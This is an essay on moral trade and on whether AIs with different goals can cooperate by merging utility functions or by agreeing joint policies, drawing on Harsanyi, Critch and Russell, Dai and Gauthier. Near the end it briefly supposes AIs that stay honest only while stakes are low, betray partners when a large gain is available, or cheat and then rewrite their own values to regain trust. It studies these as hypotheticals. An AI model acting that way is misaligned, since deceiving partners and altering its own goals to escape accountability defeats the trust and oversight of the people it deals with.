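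Moral trade can work even between people who want opposite things. Ord describes two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who each plan to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of a campaign over gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The trade doesn't require them to agree on how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each would value the two campaign donations together as a $500 gain for their own cause. Each should accept the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for that cause.

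Such deals remain rare. Thousands of American voters offered to swap votes through websites in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. But Repledge, a site set up before the 2012 election to cancel out donations to opposing parties, went offline before it had matched any. Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. One trust problem arises only when people keep their own values, since a merged agent would not have to keep asking what each person would have done without the deal. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. She can check what he eats, but no inspection or contract can show her what he would have eaten otherwise, and Paul himself may become less sure of it as the years pass.

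The deal might also change Paul's values. Ord borrows Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just things, and suggests that a meat-eater who gives up meat as part of a bargain may become more compassionate. An agreement on actions would then also change values to some extent, even though it was meant to make that unnecessary.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider moral trade on a cosmic scale. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a utilitarian minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Where two groups want the same resources, they might create what the essay calls a hybrid good. For instance, if one group values only bliss and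 the other mainly wisdom, they could fill a world with beings that are very blissful and very wise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much smaller gains from compromise between views that value every additional galaxy as much as the last and want very particular things done with each one. Two groups that care about worship but pray to different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. This limit applies to merging values as well as to agreeing on actions, because a merged agent would have the same shortage of galaxies and could not satisfy both groups with one temple.

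Threats are a more serious problem for parties who keep separate values. Paul could announce that he will buy ten chickens a week and throw them away unless Victoria does all the cleaning. He would lose little by carrying out the threat, because he doesn't care about chickens, and it might work because Victoria does. Merging values would remove the motive for such threats, at least between the parties that merged, because Paul's values would then include Victoria's. Forethought warns in its essay that carried-out threats could destroy much of the value of the future even if they used up only a small fraction of its resources, since on many views bad things count for more than good ones. It also says that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats might not be acceptable to everyone.

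Some writers would also base AI systems' behavior on agreed rules. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that developers should align an AI with standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the relevant stakeholders should negotiate those standards. An assistant that planned dinners for the flat would then follow the menu Victoria and Paul had agreed on, without having to work out whose preferences mattered more. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposed value-based commitments that would let AI agents make similar agreements with each other. But negotiated rules protect only those who have someone to speak for them. The chickens had no part in drawing up the menu, and they would also have had no part in a merger of Victoria's and Paul's values.

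### Acting on someone else's goal

All these arrangements assume that Paul can cook lentils on Monday while still wanting chicken. Economists usually explain people's actions by their own preferences, but the economist Amartya Sen has long argued that this explanation is incomplete. Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If Paul cooks lentils because seeing Victoria upset makes him miserable, he acts out of sympathy, and her happiness has become part of his own. He acts out of commitment if he would cook them even though it left him worse off.

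Sen also makes the more radical claim, in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), that people can follow rules of behavior that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. Living in a society gives them reasons to take other people's goals into account. If this is right, Paul can let Victoria's goal guide his cooking without making it his own, which supports the case for action-level compromise.

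Many philosophers find this puzzling because of the belief-desire model, on which an action comes from something the agent wants together with a belief about how to get it. When Paul reaches for the lentils, he must want something that he thinks the lentils will bring about, and that makes it his own goal. *Construing Sen on Commitment* (Pettit 2005) suggests that Sen rejects the model because he seems to assume that agents who fit it can reason only from standing goals that form an integrated system. Acting on any other goal would then look like setting one's own goals aside. According to Pettit, what Sen calls commitment is the formation of a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that puts another person's good first. Paul acquires the goal of making a dinner that Victoria can eat, and he may have that goal only for the evening.

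Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, states the difficulty as a dilemma. If Paul's commitment moves him from outside his own motives, cooking the lentils is not fully his action. If it moves him from within, it has not displaced his goals. Cudd responds by widening the theory of agency to include commitments that displace an agent's goals. Another defence of Sen appeals to joint action. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, each aims at something they are doing together, and the goal belongs to both. Similarly, Paul might cook lentils because this is what he and Victoria are doing on Mondays. This resembles team reasoning, and it doesn't require him to care about animals.

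Daniel Hausman would rather keep one broad notion of preference than recognise several, as Sen does. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that many things influence choice, but thinks that economists should study how those things shape a person's preferences. He defines a preference as a person's judgment that one option is better than another, taking everything into account. Paul likes chicken more than lentils, but on a Monday he prefers to cook lentils because he has promised to and wants to stay on good terms with Victoria. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of this kind, and Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends his account against Angner and other critics.

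Hausman's usage makes it easy to mistake an agreement for a change of values. When Paul agreed to the menu, his all-things-considered preference on Mondays changed, but his view of animals, which partly determines that preference, stayed the same. He still orders chicken when he eats alone in a restaurant, where the agreement doesn't apply.

The case for agreeing on actions therefore doesn't depend on Sen's more radical claim that people can set their own goals aside. If Pettit is right, Paul always acts on some goal of his own, but that goal can be as small as keeping to Monday's menu. A paperclip maximiser can't set its goal aside or take up a new one out of consideration for somebody else, so it could keep an agreement only as a means to more paperclips.

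## Whether a joint policy already amounts to a merged utility function

On the third view, parties who agree on a complete joint policy already behave like a single agent with a merged utility function, provided no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. The best support for this view is a mathematical result about seventy years old.

### Harsanyi's theorem

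Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, studied how a society's preferences relate to the welfare of its members, but his theorem applies to many other groups. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, suggests applying it to a family, the European Union, several alien species with common goals, or an AI that acts for a group of humans, but warns that it fits some cases better than others.

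The theorem has three conditions. First, every member of the group is rational in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, meaning that their preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. The member can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, considers no outcome so good or bad that no odds could offset it, and doesn't reverse a preference when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both options. Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Second, the group as a whole also has preferences that satisfy the four axioms. Third, the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

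Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI formed such a group, and the group's utility function also gave extra credit for blue thumbtacks. Neither AI cares about colour, so both would be indifferent between blue and grey thumbtacks, but the group would prefer blue, which breaks the third condition. Hänni's proof generalises this by treating each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If the group's list is not a combination of the members' lists, some small shift of probability between outcomes changes the group's expected utility without changing any member's.

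The third condition alone still allows a group that wants its members to be as badly off as possible, since that group is also indifferent whenever all its members are. Hänni rules out negative weights with a slightly stronger condition, which requires the group to like one lottery at least as much as another whenever every member does.

Two AIs that have only signed a treaty might object to the second condition because it assumes the pair has one coherent set of preferences, which is most of what a defender of the third view has to prove.

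### A frontier with three corners

A geometric argument reaches nearly the same conclusion without that condition. Take the two regions from the case for merging, where the north can yield 10 paperclips or 2 thumbtacks a year and the south 2 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. The two AIs have four simple joint policies:

| North makes | South makes | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| paperclips | paperclips | 12 | 0 |
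| paperclips | thumbtacks | 10 | 10 |
| thumbtacks | thumbtacks | 0 | 12 |
| thumbtacks | paperclips | 2 | 2 |

Each policy is a point on a graph, with paperclips along the bottom and thumbtacks up the side. The AIs can mix policies by tossing a coin once, at the start, and following whichever policy comes up. A fair coin between the first two rows gives an average of 11 paperclips and 5 thumbtacks, the point halfway between them. Mixing policies with different odds fills in the whole four-sided shape between the points. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge, which runs from (12, 0) through (10, 10) to (0, 12).

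If the AIs choose a point on that edge, no achievable point is better for one AI without being worse for the other, so the area above and to the right of the chosen point is empty. The shape and the empty area don't overlap, and neither has a dent in it, so a straight line fits between them. The line can't slope upwards, because it would cut into the empty area. Its slope is a rate of exchange between thumbtacks and paperclips, which gives a pair of non-negative weights. Since the whole shape lies on or below the line, no policy scores higher on the weighted sum than the chosen one.

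At the corner (10, 10), many lines fit, with the weight on paperclips anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6. Between (12, 0) and (10, 10), the only line that fits is the one along the edge. Each extra paperclip there means five fewer thumbtacks, so the weights must be 5/6 on paperclips and 1/6 on thumbtacks, and every point on that stretch scores 10.

Critch and Russell prove the general result. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some non-negative weights that add up to 1, it maximises

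w₁·E[U₁] + w₂·E[U₂]

where E stands for the expected value. If the parties share their beliefs, both expectations use the same probabilities, so this is the expected value of the single function w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. That function is the merged utility function that two AIs would write into a successor.

The proof depends on the coin. Suppose the AIs could choose only among (12, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 12) and could not randomise. The middle option would be Pareto-optimal, but no merged function would select it, because any pair of weights that sum to 1 gives at least 6 to one of the extremes and only 5 to the middle. With a coin, the AIs can average 6 of each by tossing for the extremes, so (5, 5) is no longer Pareto-optimal and no longer a counterexample.

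### The fungibility theorem

*A fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) applies the same geometry to one person torn between several values, such as their own welfare, their family's and that of all mammals. The theorem, which Nisan credits to Stuart Armstrong, starts with a set of policies and functions that score each policy on each value. The scores must satisfy a convexity condition, which requires that for any two policies and any odds, there is a policy whose scores are the average of theirs at those odds. Plans for a whole life meet this condition, since a person can choose between two plans at random today. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises a sum of the scores with fixed non-negative weights.

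The ratio of two weights determines how much of one value makes up for losing a unit of the other, which explains the word "fungibility". Someone who gives up an hour with the family for £20 on Monday and turns down £100 for a similar hour on Tuesday could have had £80 more and the same amount of family time by swapping the two decisions.

Applied to two AIs instead of two values, the theorem gives the third view a better argument than Harsanyi's, because it doesn't assume that the pair has coherent preferences. If the AIs refuse to waste anything, an observer will find that the pair's preferences are coherent, whether or not either AI meant to merge.

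However, the scores have to measure what the parties ultimately care about. A reader of Nisan's post imagined someone who needs both food and water but scores them separately, and who can have either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each. Tossing a coin between 1,000 units of food and 1,000 of water gives an average of 500 of each, which beats 100 on both scores. But the person would get only one of the two and die in about a day, whereas 100 units of each would last more than three months. The mistake is to treat food and water as separate values when both serve survival. Two AIs with nothing in common are less likely to run into this problem, but if each member of a couple wanted to be happy only if the other was, their utility functions would have to include that before anyone added them up.

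Commenters also objected that the weights depend on the options. Suppose the two AIs agree to divide every new seam of ore evenly. One seam can yield 10 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks, and another can yield 10 paperclips or 30 thumbtacks. The AIs make 5 of each from the first, and 5 paperclips and 15 thumbtacks from the second. Each division is Pareto-optimal for its seam alone. But a merged AI would accept the first division only with equal weights, and the second only with weights of 3/4 on paperclips and 1/4 on thumbtacks, so no single merged function produces both.

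Nisan answered that the parties should choose a policy for all the situations they might face before they face any of them. Dividing both seams evenly yields a total of 10 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks. If the AIs instead used all of the first seam for paperclips and all of the second for thumbtacks, they would get 10 and 30, so even division was wasteful after all. Any weight on paperclips between a half and three quarters in a merged utility function leads to the better plan.

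This seems right, but it limits the third view to complete policies. Most real agreements leave some questions to settle later, and parties who settle each question as it comes up may reach a sensible compromise every time without acting like any single agent.

### Sixty per cent of the universe

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), written soon after Dai suggested that AIs might merge, gives two cases in which they would refuse to. In the first, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite object, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they wreck the universe in a war or convert half of it each.

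Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could combine all their resources in a successor. It would have a 0.80 chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it pursued that goal, or a 0.79 chance of reaching the staple goal if it pursued that one instead. If it maximises the plain sum of the two utility functions, it will always pursue paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and won't agree to the merger. A fair coin toss between the goals would give the paperclip AI a 0.40 chance and the staple AI a 0.395 chance, which the staple AI would much prefer to nothing. But the successor would not toss the coin, because the two chances add up to only 0.795, and it can get 0.80 by pursuing paperclips.

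Other weights hardly help. With a weight of about 0.497 on paperclips and 0.503 on staples, the successor values both goals equally, and any coin toss between them just as much. The geometric result therefore still holds, since the coin toss maximises a weighted sum. But pursuing either goal for certain maximises the same sum, and the staple AI would veto pursuing paperclips for certain, while the paperclip AI would veto pursuing staples for certain. If the successor later found that its chance of success with paperclips was 0.81, it would no longer be indifferent, and the staple AI would again get nothing.

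Dai traced the problem to standard decision theory, which doesn't allow a lottery to be better than every one of its possible results. This follows from the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and this one as doing "enormous structural work". If paperclips are at least as good as staples, then by independence, replacing the coin toss's half chance of staples with a half chance of paperclips can't make it worse. The agent then gets paperclips for certain, which must be at least as good as the coin toss. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into one that is irrational by this standard, and that a theory made for individuals may not suit agents that represent groups.

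### Tossing the coin first

One repair is to draw the successor's weights at random. In the discussion of abramdemski (2018), *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, the commenter cousin_it proposed that AIs merge by considering ordinary weighted sums of their utility functions, adding tie-breaking rules where needed, and picking one of the resulting functions at random for the merged AI. In Dai's example, the founders could put all the weight on paperclips if a coin lands heads and all of it on staples if it lands tails. The successor would have an ordinary utility function and would never need to value a lottery for its own sake, and each founder would get the coin-toss chances it wanted.

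Tie-breaking rules would not solve Dai's problem by themselves, because a rule that favours staples whenever the two goals are tied gives the staple AI everything. Such rules matter at the ends of the frontier, where one party's weight can fall to zero. Suppose the merged AI cares only about paperclips and has leftover metal that cannot be made into paperclips. It is indifferent between turning this metal into thumbtacks and throwing it away, although throwing it away is not Pareto-optimal. The rule "maximise paperclips, then thumbtacks" prevents the waste.

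Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, avoids such cases by using a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal unless some alternative is better for both parties. Requiring positive weights for everyone would prevent the waste but would also exclude some Pareto-optimal points, which, as *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) explains, do not maximise any sum with strictly positive weights. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, give an exact version of the tie-breaking approach. A point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it can be reached by maximising a weighted sum, then maximising a second weighted sum among the winners, and so on for a finite number of rounds, with positive weights for everyone by the end.

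Even more simply, Dai's two AIs could toss the coin before merging anything and build a successor with the winner's utility function, much like Gatlen's lottery between an American and a Chinese AI. This solves the founders' problem, but afterwards no agent has merged values. The successor pursues only paperclips or only staples, and the compromise consists entirely of the procedure the founders agreed on. Drawing extreme weights at random has the same result. In both cases the founders have compromised over actions, and a utility function that is merely indifferent to the coin toss poorly explains why they chose this compromise.

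Alternatively, the founders could build a successor that values fairness. A commenter on Nisan's post discussed a person with one sweet left who would rather toss a coin for it than hand it to Alice or Bob. This preference fits an ordinary utility function if an outcome includes its whole history, because "Alice won the toss" is then a different outcome from "Alice got the sweet for no reason". Nisan's theorem excludes such functions by assuming that the world the agent cares about does not include the agent or its coin.

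There is a good reason to exclude utility functions that reward the procedure itself. If they are allowed, every policy maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to every history that follows the policy and 0 to all others. Every joint policy would then amount to a merged utility function, and the claim that it does would rule nothing out.

### The safe with two combinations

In Dai's second case, AIs with different beliefs find an alien safe with a combination lock. A plaque says that they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

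If the AIs stay separate, each will try its own guess, which it expects to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge and their successor averages their beliefs, it will give each guess a probability of 0.45, so trying one will be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. That is less than 2, so the successor will keep its money. The AIs foresee this and refuse to merge. The result would be the same even if each AI gave its remaining 10 per cent to the other's combination, because the average would be 0.5 and a guess would be worth 1.5.

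Tossing a coin between utility functions doesn't address this case, since both AIs value the contents of the safe equally. They disagree about facts, and the merger forces them to average their beliefs as well as their values. Dai's example doesn't refute the third view, which assumed shared beliefs, but that assumption may well fail for two AIs that developed in different galaxies.

One could reply that the successor is the only sensible agent here. Each AI values the contents at 3 and a dollar at 2, so the contents are worth $1.50 to it. At most one of the guesses is right, so the separate AIs together spend $2 to win at most $1.50 of value, and no single set of beliefs could make that a good purchase for the pair. Both expect to gain only because each thinks the other is about to waste a dollar. But each would have to agree to the merger based on its own beliefs, and on those beliefs the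 merger is a loss.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell turn this disagreement into a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, giving either one of them the whole cake or each of them half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. They know each other's beliefs, have taken them into account and still disagree.

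If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. Suppose they instead instruct it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. Before they see the cake, both prefer this policy to sharing.

A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't carry it out. With equal weights, giving the whole cake to one person scores 0.5 × 30 = 15, while halving it scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The robot therefore halves the cake whatever its colour. Other weights lead to these results:

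| Weight on Alice | What the robot does, whatever the colour | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | halves the cake | 20 | 20 |
| above 2/3 | gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose between them based on the colour. Alice would still never get more than half, so her expected utility could not exceed 20. At two thirds, Bob is in the same position.

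The robot can carry out the bet if its weights change. By Critch and Russell's main theorem, a Pareto-optimal agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the agent has since observed. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. Any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet.

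The bet is attractive only because Alice and Bob disagree. Whatever the colour, one of them will end up with 30 and the other with 0, a total of 30, whereas sharing would have given them a total of 40. An outsider adding up their utilities might therefore prefer the robot with fixed weights, but Alice and Bob, who have to agree to buy the robot, would not.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the theorem on a simulated frozen lake, a grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. One party wanted the agent to reach Goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The other wanted it to reach Goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move would fail with probability 0.2. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for Goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the second party's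 weight, relative to the first's, by 0.8, the probability that the second party had given to success. After eight successes in a row, this relative weight was about a sixth of its starting value, and the agent turned towards Goal 1. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped permanently to zero.

The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing party would expect if it kept its own beliefs about the lake. In the first run, the second party's expected reward stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply.

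### One agent, unsure whose world it is in

Critch and Russell also prove that the agent with moving weights acts exactly like one ordinary agent with an unusual belief. Moving weights may therefore still be compatible with the third view, even though a merged utility function was supposed to have fixed ones. Imagine that someone tossed a coin before switching on the robot. If the coin landed heads, the robot is in Alice's world, where cakes are usually red and only Alice's utility counts. If it landed tails, the robot is in Bob's world, where cakes are usually green and only Bob's utility counts. The robot can't see the coin, so it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each world.

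A red cake is evidence that the robot is in Alice's world. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, raises the probability of that world from 0.5 to 0.9. These are the same numbers as before, but they now represent the robot's confidence about which world it is in, and its goal never changes. Desai and colleagues say that the weights match the agent's belief about which utility function is "correct". A policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if it is the best policy for this one uncertain agent, given some starting probability for the hidden coin.

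In the discussion of *Complete Class*, cousin_it reached a similar result without using probabilities. Suppose an outcome specifies what happens in every possible world, such as the bet "Alice gets the cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green". Alice and Bob each value this bet at 27 and halving the cake in both cases at 20. An agent that maximises an equally weighted sum of their utilities over such outcomes will choose the bet over halving the cake, since it scores 27 against 20. cousin_it argued that, with outcomes defined this way, any Pareto-optimal way of merging two agents must behave like a fixed weighted sum of their utility functions.

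The third view can still hold when the parties' beliefs differ, but it needs a different merged function from the one Dai first proposed. The function has to score whole policies, or depend on a hidden coin that neither Alice nor Bob believes in, rather than score only cakes, paperclips or staples. It then includes what each party believes as well as what each party wants. If two AIs instead built a successor with a plain weighted average of their values and a plain average of their beliefs, it would behave differently, and each AI would expect to be worse off. In the cake example, each party would expect to lose 7 units of utility.

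### Two Bayesians who disagree about facts and values

The successor generally cannot have one set of beliefs and one utility function that each lie somewhere between those of its founders. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved this in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989). They considered two Bayesians, meaning agents that assign probabilities to the possible states of the world, value a prize the same in every state, and maximise expected utility. The two differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but they rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. The compromise must itself be Bayesian in this sense, and must prefer one option to another whenever both agents do. The only preferences that meet these conditions are those of the first agent and those of the second.

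In the cake example with equal starting weights, the Pareto-optimal policy weights Alice's utility by 0.45 and Bob's by 0.05 if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. Alice's utility therefore counts nine times as much as Bob's if the cake is red, and a ninth as much if it is green. An ordinary Bayesian multiplies a single utility function by the probability of each colour, which changes how much each colour matters overall but not the relative weights of Alice and Bob. The two calculations agree only if Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, if they want the same things, or if one of them has a weight of zero.

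*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), by the same three researchers, lets the value of a prize depend on the state, so that half a cake could be worth more when it is red. It finds that the conditions for a compromise between two Bayesians remain "very restrictive" even then, provided that one can still tell an agent's utilities apart from its probabilities. Critch and Russell's uncertain agent doesn't contradict either theorem, because its utility depends on the hidden coin, which is not part of the world as Alice or Bob describes it.

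Disagreement about facts is therefore a bigger obstacle to merging values than disagreement about values. Agents that share all their beliefs can always find a weighted sum to match an efficient agreement, however different their goals. But if they disagree on a single relevant probability, they may have to choose between a successor that is a normal Bayesian and an agreement that both consider efficient. If they disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, they could pool it until they agreed. In Dai's example they disagree because they have different priors, the probabilities that an agent starts with before it has any evidence, so pooling evidence might not be enough.

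### The same behavior for different reasons

Suppose the parties share their beliefs, can randomise, and have a complete and Pareto-optimal policy. An observer who watches the two regions for a century sees 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks every year. This record fits a merged AI with any weight on paperclips between one sixth and five sixths. It also fits two AIs that keep their original values and follow the joint policy because each expects to do worse without it, or two simple machines that follow an old production schedule without ever calculating an expected utility.

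The theorems can't distinguish these cases because they concern only choices. Hänni describes the link between rational preferences and a utility function as "purely behavioral", and notes that an agent with such preferences need not be built like a utility maximiser or even have a concept of utility. Nisan and Dai similarly agreed, after an exchange about the fungibility theorem, that an agent whose policy maximises a function does not have to compute expected values to make its decisions.

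A reader of Nisan's post used a comparison from medicine to defend adding values up. Researchers have fitted simple formulas to experts' past judgments and found that the formulas did better than the experts on new cases, because they were not affected by tiredness or lapses. Such a formula can predict a doctor's decisions very well, but this does not show that the doctor used it to make them.

The weights in a joint policy are often determined in a similar way, after the decision. Nash bargaining, a standard method, picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. In the discussion of *Complete Class*, a commenter called jessicata pointed out that this outcome always maximises some weighted sum, but that one can only "rationalize" it this way afterwards. To find the weights, someone has to work out the bargain first and then read the slope of the frontier at that point.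 Dai made a related objection to Nisan that if the parties have already found the policy they want by another method, it is hard to see why they should then build an agent to recompute it from weights.

The third view is therefore right about what the parties get under these conditions, but it doesn't settle what they want. Their wants would not matter if the chosen policy were certain to be carried out, as the theorems assume. Critch and Russell have a robot execute the plan, and they leave for future work the case in which the robot's owners keep some control over it. They also note that contracts which settle bets depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled. When the red cake arrives, Bob knows that he will get nothing, so if he can still reach the robot's controls, he has a reason to use them. A robot with merged values would have no such reason to interfere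 with the plan, even though its written policy was the one Bob had signed.

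## Whether an agreement on actions lasts without merged values

Bob wants the same things when the red cake arrives as he did when he signed the policy, but he no longer gains by keeping to it. The same problem can arise in an agreement that involves no bet, if one side gets its benefit before it has to do its part.

In the game by Miller and colleagues, an AI promises Alice a reward for treating it well, but has no reason to give the reward once she has done so. Suppose good treatment is worth 5 to the AI and giving the reward would reduce that by 2. If Alice believed the promise and the AI kept it, the AI would end up with 3. But she foresees that it would rather keep all 5, so she doesn't treat it well and it gets 0. Threats fail in the same way because, if punishing Alice would use up resources, the AI has no reason to do it after she has already been mean, and she knows that.

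Dai's example is a war between two countries, A and B. Both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with B surrendering on nine of the numbers and A leaving B alone on the tenth. The odds would be the same, and each would save $1 trillion. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack when it loses the roll, as long as B is worth more than about $1.1 trillion to it. A's chance of taking over B is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B would have done better to fight at the start.

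That figure assumes B accepts a bad roll. If B also breaks the agreement, they fight whatever the die shows, A wins with probability 0.9, and the agreement has saved nothing. Dai also considers letting A take over for certain and pay B for the 10 per cent chance it gave up, but once A is in control, it can take the payment back.

If A and B had merged their values, A would not want to attack. Several less drastic remedies leave both sides' values unchanged.

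### Repeated dealings

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Claudia and Laura have promised each other an exchange, and each can keep her promise or break it. Claudia's payoff comes first:

| | Laura keeps | Laura breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claudia keeps | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Claudia breaks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

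Each does better by breaking her promise, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2.

This can change if they expect more deals, with each other or with people who will hear what they did. Suppose everyone keeps promises to anyone who has never cheated an innocent partner and breaks promises to anyone who has. If there is a probability q of another deal after each one, a trader who always keeps her word expects 2/(1 − q) in total. One who cheats gets 3 now and 1 in every later deal, for an expected total of 3 + q/(1 − q). The honest trader does at least as well as the cheat if q is at least one half. When q is 0.9, the honest trader expects 20 and the cheat expects 12.

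The calculation assumes all deals are about the same size. If a cheat can get 30 from a single deal instead of 3, cheating brings 39, while honesty still brings 20. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways advanced AIs could bind themselves, argues that AIs competing to expand would face this problem. Most would be honest while the stakes were low, whatever they planned to do later, and a betrayal that wipes out the victim leaves nobody to retaliate. A reader replied that the parties could use their early dealings to arrange for many small decisions instead of a few large ones. For instance, the paperclip and thumbtack AIs could swap planets one at a time, so that neither had much to gain by cheating at any point.

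For repetition to work, Claudia's future partners also have to know whether she cheated, which becomes harder as the community grows, and agree on what counts as cheating. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) considers companies that separately train AIs to negotiate for them. One AI might aim for the largest total payoff and another for the best result for whoever gets less. Each may then treat the other's idea of a fair deal as a breach. In simulations, agents that could switch between such norms cooperated much more, but an agent that will accept several norms is also easier to exploit. A joint policy written in advance avoids disagreement about what counts as cheating in the situations it covers.

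An AI that can rewrite its utility function also has less to fear from a bad reputation. Miller and colleagues point out that it could cheat Alice in public and then visibly alter itself so that its next partner would believe it. Partners who know this will trust its reputation less from the start.

### Outside enforcement

A court can enforce a single deal by fining cheats. Claudia gains 1 by cheating, so if the court catches cheats with probability r, she will keep her promise whenever r times the fine is more than 1. If the court catches half of them, the fine must be more than 2.

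The strongest parties may have no court above them to enforce an agreement. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites standard theories of international relations, according to which nations struggle to avoid war indefinitely, even when they would all prefer peace, mainly because they cannot reliably commit to it. AIs in that position might jointly build an arbitrator that judges whether a party's promises are sincere but does not punish anyone. Building it together would make it harder for any single AI to bias it.

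The arbitrator would have to be far more capable than the AIs it judged, and nobody knows by how much. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, yet they can't fully explain the behavior of a nematode worm that has 302. A reader questioned this comparison because biologists may know how the worm's neurons are connected but not how strongly. The arbitrator would also have to grow as the AIs grew, using resources they contributed. They would contribute only if the deals it made possible were worth more than those resources.

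Simple automatic devices need less upkeep and are easier to inspect. The Soviet Union appears to have built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, with very little human involvement. But such a device is better suited to carrying out a threat than to managing a complicated contract, and it can misfire. Unusual weather, among other things, has brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake.

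### Constrained maximisation and resolute choice

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational people would keep their agreements even without courts or the prospect of future deals. The usual theory of rational choice describes what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever has the highest expected utility at the time. A constrained maximiser instead does her part in a fair and efficient arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs and gains when everyone cooperates. Otherwise, she acts like a straightforward maximiser. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier concluded that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility.

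If Claudia and Laura are both constrained maximisers and each can tell that the other is, they keep their promises and get 2 each. If either is a straightforward maximiser and the other can tell, they get 1 each. Claudia therefore never does worse by being a constrained maximiser, and sometimes does better.

That depends on people recognising each other's dispositions. Suppose constrained maximisers always recognise each other but spot a straightforward maximiser only with probability d, and get 0 when they miss one. If d is 0.9, constrained maximisers do better on average as long as they make up more than a ninth of the population. If d is 0.6, they need to make up more than two thirds of it. If d is one half or less, they never do better. Gauthier called people translucent, meaning that others can often, though not always, see their real intentions, and he thought they were translucent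 enough for the argument to work. Some critics doubt this.

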